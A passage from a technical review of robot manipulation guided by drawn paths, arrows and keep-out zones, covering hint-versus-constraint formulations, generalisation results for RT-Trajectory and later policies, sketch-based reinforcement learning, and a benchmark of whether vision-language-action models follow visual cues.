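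Repeated drawings can help show which details are deliberate. In a method that Zhi and colleagues published in 2023, the user draws each movement several times. A dip that appears in every drawing is probably intentional. Few people would want to repeat every drawing, though.

### Hint or constraint

The difference between "go roughly this way" and "follow exactly this route" has a standard mathematical form. Let d(τ) be the greatest distance between the robot's path τ and the drawn line, and let C(τ) be the cost of everything else that matters, such as time and effort. On a strict reading, the robot should

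minimise C(τ), subject to d(τ) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest deviation allowed. On a loose reading, it should

minimise C(τ) + λ·d(τ)

where λ is the weight given to the drawing.

Suppose C is the time in seconds. One route stays within 1 centimetre of the line and takes 6 seconds, while a shortcut strays 15 centimetres and takes 4. On the loose reading, the robot minimises a total that is 6 + λ for the first route and 4 + 15λ for the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut whenever λ is below about 0.14 seconds per centimetre. On the strict reading with ε = 5 centimetres, the shortcut is forbidden however much time it saves. But if someone puts a large box on the line, the strict reading may leave the robot no permitted route, so that it has to stop even where the loose reading would let it go round the box.

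RT-Trajectory uses neither formula and follows the line as closely as it can. Gu and colleagues suggest, as future work, enforcing the line more strictly in chosen regions, such as near fragile objects. In the first formula, ε would then vary along the line. It might be 2 centimetres beside the laptop and 20 over the bare counter. VIEW is strict only at the waypoints, because its motion planner chooses the route between them.

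Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, built both readings into one system. It steers a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement by removing noise in steps. For a sketched path, the system adds a penalty

ξ = Σₜ ‖sₜ − zₜ‖

where sₜ is the robot's planned position at step t and zₜ is the matching point on the sketch. At each step of noise removal, the system nudges the plan towards a lower penalty, with an adjustable weight. The penalty compares positions step by step, so a robot that stays on the line but runs late is penalised as well.

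A user can also push the arm by hand. A plan then has zero cost if it begins with exactly the positions into which the user pushed the arm, and infinite cost otherwise. The system therefore treats the push as a constraint, rather than as a hint like a drawing.

In simulated mazes, following the sketch more closely led to more collisions with the walls. Wang and colleagues count avoiding collisions as part of what the user wants, although the user never draws it. They trace part of the problem to simple guidance, which roughly adds a path's likelihood under the policy to its match with the sketch. A path can therefore be chosen because it matches the sketch well, even if it is very unlikely under the policy. Their own sampling method roughly multiplies the two, so a path has to do reasonably well on both. It gave the best balance between following the sketch and avoiding collisions.

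The arrow over the laptop poses the same conflict. If the cup is full of coffee, a robot that follows the line exactly will carry it over the laptop, which the user might have forbidden if asked.

*RoboPrompt* provides a dial between the drawing and the policy. A small model first converts the drawn line into a draft movement a. The system then mixes the draft with random noise,

z = (1 − γ)·a + γ·noise

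and an existing policy removes the noise. With γ = 0 the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and with γ = 1 it ignores the drawing. In this simple form, even a low setting can change the draft a great deal, so Zou and colleagues add a correction that makes the dial close to linear.

In one test, a robot could put a piece of bread in a pot or in either of two toaster slots, and the written instruction was the same for all three. Users intervened with drawings or typed directions, and across three policies the robot moved in the indicated direction after 97 to 100 percent of these interventions. This score doesn't measure how closely the robot followed a drawn line or show whether it would stay within a limit.

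The dial, γ, also applies to the whole drawing. Zou and colleagues raise γ each time the robot plans its next group of movements, so the arm follows the drawing most closely at the beginning. It would follow the line less closely near a laptop halfway along than over the bare counter before it, although the user needs it to follow more closely near the laptop.

### Drawn keep-out zones

It may be easier to mark the laptop as off limits than to draw a safe route past it. Some robot vacuum cleaners already let users draw keep-out areas on a floor map. *AnyUser* extends this to photographs, on which users can outline an area to clean or an area to avoid.

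The same loop can stand for opposite instructions. *Sketching Robot Programs On the Fly* (Porfirio, Stegner and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier interface in which a lasso always meant "vacuum this area". *AnyUser* uses the photograph and an optional note, such as "vacuum under the table but not the rug", to determine which instruction is meant.

None of the seven commands in *AnyUser* declares an area forbidden, so a drawn keep-out zone is closer to a strong hint than to a constraint. The robot stays out of the zone only if the network chooses movements that lead around it. Live obstacle detection can help the robot avoid a plant, but not a rug, which isn't an obstacle.

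*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes a system that turns outlines of objects into an actual constraint on the robot's movement. Software outlines objects in several camera views and combines the outlines into 3D boxes. It also covers the robot arm with imaginary spheres. A safety controller then keeps every sphere from touching any box, whatever movement the policy proposes.

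The outlines come from an image model, but a user's loop around the laptop could in principle replace them. The software would still need a height for the zone. If the zone reached the ceiling, the robot couldn't follow the arrow over the laptop, but it could if the zone ended 10 centimetres above the keyboard. The cup would also need spheres, because constraining only the arm doesn't stop the cup from hitting the screen. The arm's spheres do protect the laptop from the robot's elbow, which a line for the gripper does not.

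### How long does a drawing stay valid?

Different parts of one drawn line can depend on different objects, and the drawing doesn't show which. Users of RT-Trajectory draw on the first camera image. Suppose a user draws an arrow from a cup, around a laptop, to a shelf. Before the robot starts, someone slides the cup 10 centimetres to the left and the laptop 20 centimetres to the right. The tail of the arrow should now move with the cup, and the head should stay on the shelf. The curve should move with the laptop only if the user drew it to avoid the laptop.

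*RT-Trajectory* keeps the original line, and the policy's training alone determines how it reconciles that line with the current images of the cup. *AnyUser* uses the photograph to interpret the drawing and live camera images to adjust the movement. The live images help if a chair has appeared on the route, but they don't settle whether a marked area should move with the plate that was in it.

*RoboPrompt* gives each drawing an expiry date. At the m-th new plan after the user draws, the dial is set to

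γₘ = min(k₀ + m·Δk, N)/N

where N is the policy's total number of noise-removal steps, k₀ is the starting value and Δk is the increase per plan. With N = 10 and both k₀ and Δk equal to 2, the settings are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the drawing has no effect from the fifth plan on. This suits a brief correction, after which the policy should finish the task by itself. But the schedule depends only on the number of plans, so a drawing can expire before the robot has completed the movement, or remain in force after someone has moved the cup.

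The user may also want an instruction that stays in force indefinitely. Porfirio and colleagues built a system called Tabula for such cases. The user states the core of a task aloud and draws the rest on a map of the building, and the software combines the two into a program that can include loops and triggers. In their example, a shop manager wants a robot to go to a spill without driving through it, warn anyone who approaches, and return to its charger once the floor is clean.

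In an early version of Tabula that used only speech, words such as "if" and "when" led the software to treat a phrase as a trigger. "When someone says 'hello'" made the robot wait for a greeting instead of giving one. An arrow has no equivalent of "when", and an arrow used as a standing instruction would also have to apply to cups in other places. The software would therefore have to record that the arrow began at a cup and discard the exact starting point.

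### Ways to settle the meaning

A fixed convention adds no work at the time of drawing. If everyone knows that an arrow's tail marks the point to grasp, nobody has to ask whose path the arrow shows. But users have to learn the convention, and what they learn from RT-Trajectory will mislead them about VIEW. Conventions also leave some marks ambiguous. In Li and colleagues' scheme, only the context shows whether a circle marks a place to grasp, a button to press or a pivot.

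An added sentence works well for what a picture can't show, such as "just this once" or "don't touch the laptop", but is less suited to indicating which 30 centimetres of a line the robot must follow exactly. When five people tried the speech-only version of Tabula, they undid a command or started over about 1.5 times per task on average, often because the software had misheard or misclassified what they said. Its keyword matching is primitive by today's standards, so a current system would probably do better. But one participant also pointed out that speech can be unclear about who is meant when a task involves several people, and better recognition would not fix that. If the words contradict the drawing, the robot also has to choose between them.

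The robot can instead show its interpretation and wait for approval. VIEW's written plan allows this, but "move the cup to the shelf" is compatible with every item listed at the start of this section, so the user could approve that plan and still get the wrong route. To be useful, the plan has to cover the choices the drawing left open.

In *Action-Sketcher*, the model draws its plan as boxes and arrows on the camera image. After each reasoning step, the user can move a box or redraw an arrow before the robot acts. Users can do this to correct an arrow that ends in the wrong place, or to make a workable plan follow a preference or safety rule, such as avoiding the laptop. But an arrow drawn by a model is as ambiguous as one drawn by a person. The user may approve an arrow thinking it shows the cup's path, while the software applies it to the gripper. An animation of the arm carrying the cup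 would reveal that misunderstanding, though it could not show whether the robot will repeat the task tomorrow.

The software can also ask the user what a sketch means. *SketchDynamics* (2026), which deals with sketches for animation rather than robots, matches the question to the degree of ambiguity. In mild cases, the system asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a line is a motion path. If a sketch has several plausible meanings, it shows a preview of each and the user picks one. It also stores the answers and reuses them when the user edits the same sketch later. On a robot, stored answers could gradually teach the software the user's own drawing conventions, so the user would have less to learn. But an old answer could be wrong for a new task, and a mistake with a real cup is harder to undo than one in an animation.

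The arrow over the laptop leaves at least four choices open: whether the route is free or fixed, whether the arrow applies to the cup or the gripper, whether it crosses the laptop deliberately or by accident, and whether it means one movement or a standing instruction. Four such choices give 16 combinations, and the robot might need to ask up to four yes-or-no questions to settle them. Answering those could take longer than drawing the arrow did.

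The robot doesn't need to resolve every ambiguity. If it carries the cup along the drawn line, above the laptop, it satisfies the user whether they wanted that exact route, any route, or only for the cup to stay above the laptop. It can ask whether to repeat the task after the first cup is on the shelf. But if the cup is full of coffee, the robot should first ask whether the user wants it carried over the laptop.

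## Do drawings work for tasks the robot was never trained on?

An instruction the robot has never seen can still call for a movement similar to one it has learned. To fold a towel, a gripper closes on one corner, rises, crosses the table, comes down and opens. It does much the same when it moves a can next to a bottle. Gu and colleagues base their case for drawn paths on such similarities.

A language policy trained on picking and placing has no training example that matches the word "fold", but a policy that takes paths as input can interpolate between the movements it learned for similar curves. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) makes the same argument about wiping a table and sliding a block across a desk, and cites RT-Trajectory as evidence.

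If this argument is right, a drawn path should help most when the task is new but the movement is familiar. There is less reason to expect success when the movement is unlike anything in the training data.

### Seven skills absent from training

The roughly 73,000 demonstrations used to train RT-Trajectory cover 542 tasks, but most are variations on a few skills. In 337 of the tasks, the robot moves one object near another, and in 166 it puts an object into a container or takes one out. In the other 39, it picks up, knocks over or stands up an object, or opens or closes a drawer.

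Gu and colleagues tested seven other skills, including putting fruit into unfamiliar containers, picking an object up from a chair, folding a towel and turning an office chair. They compared RT-Trajectory with three policies. RT-1 takes sentences as instructions and was trained on the same demonstrations. RT-2 also takes sentences, but its training included questions and answers about images from the internet as well. RT-1-Goal takes a photograph of the finished scene.

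| Policy | Task specification | Success on the seven skills |
|---|---|---|
| RT-Trajectory (2.5D) | Path with heights | 67% |
| RT-Trajectory (2D) | Flat path | 50% |
| RT-1-Goal | Photograph | 26% |
| RT-1 | Sentence | 17% |
| RT-2 | Sentence | 11% |

Neither language policy folded the towel, while both versions of RT-Trajectory folded it in three of four scenes. Towel folding best illustrates the argument, but four scenes are a very small sample. Still, the overall gap between policies given paths and those given sentences is much too large to be chance.

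The language policies' few successes also fit the argument. RT-1 did best at restocking a drawer (42 percent), where the instructions resembled those it had learned for putting objects into containers. RT-2 succeeded only at restocking and at placing fruit. Its success rate at placing fruit was 33 percent, compared with zero for RT-1. RT-2's knowledge from the internet may have helped with the unfamiliar containers, but the policy never succeeded with the towel or either chair task.

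The policies probably did not all get the same number of trials. The paper lists 58 scenes in one place and 64 trials per policy in another, and RT-1's 17 percent on the office chair can't result from ten trials. This makes the exact percentages a little uncertain, but not the ranking of paths above sentences.

### How new were the movements?

To measure how far the test movements lay from the training data, Gu and colleagues used the discrete Fréchet distance. Imagine two people who each walk along one path, joined by a leash. Either may wait at a point, but neither may turn back. The distance between the paths is the length of the shortest leash that lets both people reach the end. For paths P and Q with first points p₀ and q₀, it is

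F(P, Q) = max{ d(p₀, q₀), min[ F(P′, Q′), F(P, Q′), F(P′, Q) ] }

where d is the ordinary distance between two points, and P′ and Q′ are the paths without their first points. The three options in the square brackets stand for both people stepping forward, only the one on Q, or only the one on P. Once one of them has reached the end, only the other moves.

Suppose path P moves a can and path Q folds a towel, with each point given as distance along the table and height above it, in centimetres. P has the points (0, 0), (10, 12) and (20, 0). Q has the points (0, 0), (10, 9), (12, 9) and (24, 0). The person on P waits at the top while the other takes an extra step:

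| Point on P | Point on Q | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (10, 12) | (10, 9) | 3 |
| (10, 12) | (12, 9) | 3.6 |
| (20, 0) | (24, 0) | 4 |

The longest of these is 4 centimetres. No other order of steps would allow a shorter leash, because both people have to finish at the ends of their paths, which are 4 centimetres apart. The distance from P would be 24 centimetres if the robot followed Q backwards, and about 33 centimetres if it followed Q 30 centimetres lower, as it might on a chair seat.

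Gu and colleagues compared the gripper's positions during the tests with those in every training recording. Movements for the new skills were generally farther from their nearest matches than movements for closing the top drawer, a skill the policy had trained on. In one case the robot had to reach down for a bottle, and all the nearest recordings showed it closing the middle drawer, which does not take the gripper low enough.

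Other movements were similar to ones in the training data. Putting fruit into a tall bowl and pushing the office chair both resembled some recordings of moving one object near another. The seven skills therefore tested a mixture of interpolation and new movement, as Gu and colleagues conclude. They did not report whether success fell as movements became less like those in training, which would have tested the transfer argument more directly.

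The distance also doesn't measure the wrist's rotation or the opening and closing of the gripper. Even a small distance can mean failure, since a gripper that closes a few centimetres too high picks up nothing.

### Tested drawings against untested sentences

Gu and colleagues picked the drawings in this comparison by trying them out on a spare copy of the policy. They don't describe a similar search for sentences.

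A simple example shows how much such a search can help. Suppose half of all drawings are good and work 90 percent of the time, while the other half are poor and work 30 percent of the time. An untested drawing then succeeds in 60 percent of trials. The first drawing to work on the spare copy is a good one with probability 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so on another copy it succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

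The search adds 15 percentage points in this example. The 2.5D version beat RT-1 by about 50 points, so an effect of this size would reduce its lead but not remove it.

Searching for better wording might have helped the sentences too. The towel instruction took the form "fold towel from bottom right". An instruction to move one corner near another would have been closer to the 337 training tasks about moving one object near another. RT-1 might still have failed, since it had no training with towels or corners, but the experiment doesn't show how much of its failure came from the wording.

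The goal photographs had a different problem because each came from the last moment of the attempt that had supplied the drawing. In any scene where no drawing worked, the photograph would have shown a failed attempt, so even a policy that matched it perfectly would have failed.

The language policies, RT-1 (2022) and RT-2 (2023), are also old, and newer models follow unfamiliar instructions much better. *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that follows sequences of three to six instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it never trained in. The model also did much better than earlier ones when told to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what the robot always did in its training data.

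A person can coach this model through tasks absent from its training, such as toasting a bagel, with a series of detailed sentences. This applies the transfer argument to language, since the whole task is new but each sentence resembles one from the training data. The model doesn't take drawn paths as input, so the paper doesn't compare coaching with drawing. The paper also says that the training data are so broad that it is hard to quantify how new a test instruction is.

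### Adding a path to a newer policy

The best-controlled recent test is in *GT-VLA* (Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath, 2026), which starts from π0.5, the 2025 policy also used in the comparison of boxes and descriptions. A general-purpose VLM splits an instruction into skills and picks a target point on the image for each one. A small network then draws a path from the gripper to that point, and the policy acts on the camera image with the path drawn over it. No person draws the paths, but the test still shows what a path adds to a modern policy.

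All the policies were trained on the same two sets of simulated LIBERO tasks and tested on three others, with 500 trials per set. The high LIBERO scores in other papers usually come from policies trained on demonstrations of the test tasks, which Zhong and colleagues deliberately left out.

| Policy | New goals | New layouts | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 16.2% | 29.6% | 1.6% | 15.8% |
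| AtomicVLA (separate networks for each skill) | 30.2% | 46.8% | 24.6% | 33.9% |
| GT-VLA with the target point but no path | 32.2% | 39.6% | 20.8% | 30.9% |
| GT-VLA | 38.8% | 50.8% | 41.8% | 43.8% |

The columns are named after the three LIBERO sets (Goal, Spatial and Object), but the tasks in each set can differ from training in more than one way.

GT-VLA beat π0.5 by 28 percentage points, and the path accounted for about 13 of them. The other 15 or so remained when the researchers removed the path but kept the target point and the separate networks for each skill. The path helped most with new objects, where it doubled the success rate. With new layouts, GT-VLA was only 4 points ahead of AtomicVLA, which uses no path, and their confidence intervals overlap.

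Even the 13 points may not all come from the shape of the path. The version without a path received the target as numbers, with nothing drawn on the image. Point-VLA had already done better with a drawn box than with the same box's coordinates. A version with only a dot drawn on the target would show how much the rest of the line contributes.

The gain also depended on how the policy was trained. During training, Zhong and colleagues sometimes hid the scene and showed only the path, sometimes hid the path, and sometimes bent it slightly. Leaving out any one of these changes lowered average success to between 30.6 and 33.3 percent, about the level of the version with no path. The researchers interpret this to mean that the policy has to learn both to rely on the path and to tolerate its errors.

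Inaccurate paths were the largest cause of failure in simulation, accounting for 36.5 percent of failed trials. A person who draws carefully might avoid many of these. About another fifth of the failures occurred because a flat line is ambiguous about depth, a problem that a person's drawing would also have.

This test provides little evidence about new skills such as folding towels. GT-VLA has one network for each of five kinds of skill: picking up, placing, opening, closing, and turning something on or off. All five appear in its training data, and it has no network for anything else. Its results show that a path helps a policy apply skills it has already learned to new tasks. RT-Trajectory's test also included skills the robot had never practised, but nobody seems to have repeated that part with a current policy and an equally strong language baseline.

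### New objects, new scenes and new movements

Paths help with unfamiliar objects mainly because the policy no longer has to recognise them. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. They trained a policy to accept several kinds of command: whole tasks, smaller steps, simple motions such as "move left", points on the image, and paths for the gripper. A human operator then steered a real arm through tasks using only one kind of command at a time.

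Points and paths worked best for objects whose names were not in the training data. The arm could grasp these objects because they were shaped much like familiar ones, as long as something other than a name showed the arm where to go.

Other results are less clear. In *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to follow paths drawn by a VLM that also splits the task into written steps. This raised the average score on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks, from 0.24 to 0.39, but the score for new categories of object rose only from 0.22 to 0.23. On a real arm, the method did clearly better than π0.5 with new types of object. A path can lead the gripper to an unfamiliar object, but it doesn't show how to hold it, and the model that draws the path still has to find the right object.

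The evidence mostly favours paths when the scene changes. Liu and colleagues found that paths raised the score from 0.25 to 0.39 when the table and background had new textures. But paths also raised it from 0.37 to 0.54 on familiar tasks, so much of the benefit was not specific to new conditions. Hwang and colleagues report that their paths with depth had the largest advantage when the scene's appearance changed or when the wording, layout or objects were new.

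Gu and colleagues tried RT-Trajectory in four rooms in two new buildings, with new furniture, lighting and objects. The robot opened a cabinet with a hinged door, although it had trained only on sliding drawers, and put an unfamiliar pan on a stove. The researchers reported no success rates for these demonstrations, and said the drawings needed little to moderate adjustment.

A drawn path should have its clearest advantage over an ordinary task description when the movement is new, because it shows the movement itself. But a two-dimensional path leaves out force and rotation, as *HAMSTER* (2025) acknowledges. When Li and colleagues rebuilt RT-Trajectory to compare it with CrayonRobo, the rebuilt version's main weakness was the wrist's angle.

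The experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that other kinds of command share the advantage of drawings. Every kind they tried worked better than a description of the whole task, and words for simple motions were the best single kind overall. A command like "move left" or a stretch of curve can occur in a new task just as it did in the training tasks. When the operator could choose freely among all the kinds of command, the robot succeeded in nearly every trial.

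Two features of this experiment may have favoured the motion words. The operator could give a new command every two seconds, so a vague instruction did little harm. The paths were also given as pixel coordinates in the text, and a policy might follow a line drawn on the image better. Still, a fair test of drawings now needs a language baseline with commands as detailed as the motion words, because comparing a path with "fold the towel" changes both the form of the instruction and the amount of detail about the movement.

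### When the policy lacks the skill

A path can only direct what a policy is able to do. If no drawing makes the robot fold the towel, the user can still use drawings to teach it. *Sketch-to-Skill*, by Yu and colleagues, converts drawings into practice material for reinforcement learning. Its procedure has four stages:

1. The user draws the gripper's path on images from two cameras, ideally at right angles to each other.
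2. A network converts the two drawings into one smooth path in space.
3. The robot follows this path without reacting to what happens, while a computer records the images and movements as demonstrations.
4. A policy learns by behaviour cloning from these recordings, then improves by trial and error.

The network in the second stage compresses each of the two drawings to 32 numbers, then uses both sets to compute 20 control points that define a smooth curve called a B-spline. The network learned from 22,000 simulated movements and about 85 real ones, each paired with its projections in the two views. Small random changes to the compressed numbers produce several slightly different paths from one pair of drawings.

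During trial and error, the robot receives a reward r of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. With so little feedback, a robot that starts with random movements may take a very long time to succeed even once. The drawings help in two ways. At each step, the program compares the action that the cloned policy proposes with the one from the policy still being trained, and carries out whichever it expects to lead to more reward. It also adds a term for resemblance to the drawn paths:

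r̂ = r + λ·log D(p, Δp, g)

D is a second network's estimate of the probability that a movement came from the sketch-based demonstrations. The gripper's position is p, the direction of its next movement is Δp, and g is information about the task, such as the target's location. The added term is zero when D is 1 and becomes more negative as the movement looks less like the drawings. With λ = 0.1 and D = 0.5, the term is about −0.07.

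Values of λ from 0.005 to 0.1 worked about equally well, but performance fell sharply at 0.5. The drawings were too rough to be more than a hint. In a simulated assembly task, the method reached 93 percent success. Without the resemblance term, it reached 20 percent after the same amount of training and 98 percent after 100,000 steps, so the term sped up learning without raising the final success rate.

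Yu and colleagues report that, across the main simulated tasks, their drawing-based method achieved about 96 percent of the performance of a similar method that started from high-quality demonstrations. It succeeded about 2.7 times as often as reinforcement learning alone. For six of the seven tasks, they compared three sets of drawings with three demonstrations.

They also trained a real arm on three tasks:

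| Task | After copying the sketch-based demonstrations | After trial and error | Steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 80% | 80% | 30,000 |
| Press a toaster's button | 60% | about 90% | 10,000 |
| Move bread from a toaster to a plate | 36% | about 80% | 30,000 |

Practice helped most with the bread task, where the robot had to grasp something and the drawings did not show when to close the gripper. It did not improve button pressing, which the robot had already learned fairly well from copying alone. The later figures come from the training runs themselves, so they are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

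At 7.5 steps per second, 30,000 steps amount to a little over an hour of robot motion. A person also had to put the objects back after each attempt and tell the program when the robot had succeeded. On the real arm, the policy controlled only the gripper's position and opening, not its angle, so the experiments don't show whether the robot can learn through practice the wrist rotation that a drawing leaves out. Yu and colleagues consider the method best suited to short tasks with an intuitive path.

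RT-Trajectory needs a drawing for every attempt but no further training. *Sketch-to-Skill* needs new drawings and practice for each task, after which its policy works without drawings. A user with an unfamiliar towel would sensibly try a drawn path first and train the robot only if several drawings failed. *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* supports both uses of a sketch by turning free-form drawings and notes into a range of possible movements. The robot can follow the average movement immediately and use the variations for reinforcement learning.

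## Do current robot models follow the marks they are shown?

RT-Trajectory, CrayonRobo and Point-VLA each learned from examples labelled with their own kind of drawing. Most VLAs learn from sentences, so it is unclear what they do when a drawing appears on their camera image. Qian and colleagues built the LIBERO-VIFO benchmark to find out, and tested seven VLAs from 2025 and 2026 on the simulated LIBERO tasks.

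### Four tests

LIBERO-VIFO contains 1,347 visual cues for 40 tasks, in eight families: written text, geometric symbols such as arrows and target regions, ghost trajectories, pictures of the task, hand gestures, signs, highlights and machine-readable codes. A ghost trajectory is a series of faint copies of an object at later points in its movement, so it shows the object's path rather than the gripper's. Software adds the cue to every camera image throughout the attempt and moves symbols along with the objects they refer to.

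Each cue goes through four tests:

1. **Comprehension.** The model answers four multiple-choice questions about a still image: whether it contains a cue, what the cue means, which objects or places it refers to and what the robot should do.
2. **Permitted following.** The instruction is to follow the visual cue and complete the task, so only the cue identifies the task.
3. **Conflict.** The sentence specifies one task and the cue another.
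4. **No language.** The instruction is empty, but the cue is still there.

In the last three tests, the score is the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes the task. The table also gives each model's success with an ordinary sentence and no cue.

| Model | All four questions right | Ordinary sentence | Permitted following | Conflict: did the sentence's task | No language: did the cue's task |
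|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.1% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| π0.5 | 1.2% | 96.9% | 55.5% | 94.6% | 49.7% |
| MolmoAct2 | 16.6% | 97.2% | 33.5% | 95.4% | 35.6% |
| Action-Sketcher | 1.9% | 96.9% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 60.1% |
| InstructVLA | 17.6% | 95.8% | 50.9% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 11.5% | 98.9% | 56.8% | 92.7% | 44.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 8.4% | 98.7% | 40.6% | 88.9% | 32.4% |

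In the conflict test, no model completed the task indicated by the cue. Action-Sketcher's figure of 60.1 percent may be slightly too high, since its results for the eight families average 55.1 percent.

### Understanding a cue and acting on it

The best score, 17.6 percent, is compatible with moderate success on each question, because a cue counts only if the model answers all four correctly. If a model answered each question correctly 60 percent of the time, and its answers were independent, it would get all four right for only 0.6⁴ = 13 percent of cues.

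The scores on the separate questions are more informative. A model that worked out the action from the cue should detect the cue at least as often as it chooses the right action. But Action-Sketcher detected the cue in 36.1 percent of cases and chose the right action in 68.0 percent, and π0.5 detected the cue in 19.9 percent and chose the right action in 54.6 percent. Both models must have chosen many of the right actions without using the cue, perhaps by judging which action suited the scene. OpenVLA-OFT detected the cue in only 4.5 percent of cases, which is so low that its training on robot actions may have left it bad at answering questions.

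MolmoAct2 answered all four comprehension questions correctly almost nine times as often as Action-Sketcher, but completed about half as many tasks when instructed to follow the cue. This may be because answering questions and moving an arm depend on different parts of a model's training. MolmoAct2's robot training included no drawn paths, whereas Action-Sketcher learned to act on boxes and arrows that it draws itself.

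Researchers have found a similar gap with language instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from a VLA's internal activity with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the instruction made little difference to the robot's behaviour. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found that policies represent the instruction internally, but it only weakly affects which action they choose.

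Geometric symbols and ghost trajectories are the closest of the eight families to the arrows and drawn paths in earlier sections.

| Model | Symbols, permitted | Symbols, no language | Ghost trajectories, permitted | Ghost trajectories, no language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| π0.5 | 52.6% | 43.7% | 55.9% | 31.6% |
| MolmoAct2 | 34.0% | 29.9% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
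| Action-Sketcher | 30.4% | 21.6% | 56.9% | 42.7% |
| InstructVLA | 49.3% | 37.4% | 45.9% | 19.5% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 51.9% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 31.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 36.5% | 27.6% | 45.1% | 28.5% |

When allowed to follow the cue, the models averaged 36 percent for symbols and 42 percent for ghost trajectories. They did best, at 54 percent, with text printed on the image, which still gives the instruction in words.

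Action-Sketcher plans with boxes and arrows, yet it did worst on geometric symbols. It did best on machine-readable codes, where it scored 70.9 percent even though it answered only 27.5 percent of the questions about them correctly. A robot policy is unlikely to have learned to decode a QR code, so it probably inferred the task from something other than the code.

### Could the scene alone give the task away?

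Many LIBERO scenes appear in training with only one task. If a policy has seen a certain arrangement of objects only when putting the soup in the basket, it can do that task without any instruction. To show that a cue matters, an experiment needs a control in which the robot receives neither a sentence nor a cue. Qian and colleagues report no such control, though they acknowledge that some of the behaviour may come from shortcuts or familiar scenes.

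Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran this control on two of the same models, using all four LIBERO task sets.

| Model | No sentence, no cue | No sentence, with cue | Permitted following |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 59.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 49.7% | 55.5% |

Without a sentence, neither model did better with a cue than without one. The scene is enough to explain these two models' results, though Qian and colleagues interpret their no-language results as a sign of an emerging risk that robots will obey unauthorised cues. The scene could also explain most of π0.5's 55.5 percent in the permitted test. The other five models have no matching control, so their results could reflect the cue, the scene or both.

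The comparison is approximate because it combines two studies, and results from such controls vary considerably between studies. On the LIBERO-Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded without an instruction in 56.6 percent of trials in one study and 31.6 percent in another, so a difference of a few points between studies means little.

The LIBERO-Goal tasks would allow a better test because all ten share one scene, so the scene doesn't identify the task. Without instructions, both models succeeded in only about 10 percent of LIBERO-Goal trials, compared with 98.2 percent for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object. If a cue raised success on LIBERO-Goal well above 10 percent, the robot would have to be using it. Qian and colleagues report results by family of cue but not by task set.

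The problem also appears in RoboCasa, another simulator. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on images alone completed 44.6 percent of trials across 24 tasks there, while the same model with instructions completed 47.8 percent.

The scene doesn't explain every result, however. OpenVLA-OFT completed 83.1 percent of tasks with highlights and no language, but only 3.3 percent with geometric symbols. Since it did much better with no cue at all, the symbols probably interfered with its view of the scene. Its complete failure in the permitted test is harder to explain. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of LIBERO-Object trials when given gibberish instead of an instruction, so an unfamiliar sentence alone should not have reduced its success to zero on those tasks.

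### When the words and the cue disagree

In the conflict test, no model completed the task shown by the cue, while all seven completed the task given in the sentence in at least 83.6 percent of attempts. Qian and colleagues conclude that language has clear priority, but add that the models' limited ability to follow cues may partly explain why none completed the cue's task. A robot that can't follow arrows will also fail to follow a stranger's arrow, but that would change if it got better at following them.

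The zero also depends on which of the two tasks the robot had practised in that scene, and Qian and colleagues do not specify this. Fang, Feng and colleagues gave models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4 percent of trials and the scene's usual task in 78.6 percent. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2 and 60.9 percent.

These models usually perform tasks they were trained on, regardless of the written instruction. Their success at the written task in LIBERO-VIFO therefore suggests that it was usually one they had been trained on. If the visual cue showed a task they had not been trained on, they might have ignored it for that reason, rather than because they prioritize language.

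It would help to swap the two, so that the cue shows the practised task, the sentence names a new one, and habit favours the cue. On LIBERO-Goal, where the robot has practised ten tasks in the same scene, the cue and the sentence could both specify practised tasks. Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT follows sentences well under those conditions, completing the named task in 97 percent of trials after they replaced the instruction.

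The cues had some effect even when the robot didn't follow them. Compared with trials that used an ordinary sentence and no cue, success at the task described in the sentence fell by 13 percentage points for Action-Sketcher and 10 for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but only about 2 for π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The drops may come from the conflict between the cue's meaning and the sentence's, or just from having something drawn over the picture. Testing a meaningless shape of the same size would distinguish these explanations.

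### Making a policy depend on the mark

Adding marks to the training images doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn to use them. Xie and Alanwar trained OpenVLA on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations with a coloured square painted in the corner of every image. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square and the written instruction each identified the task.

The policy never learned to use the square. When the square and the sentence indicated different tasks, it completed the one in the sentence in 92 percent of trials, compared with 93 percent for a policy trained without squares. When the sentence was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8 percent of trials, compared with 3 to 6 percent for the other policy. Xie and Alanwar explain that the model could already use language and the sentences were enough to fit the training data, so training did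 not require it to learn what the colours meant.

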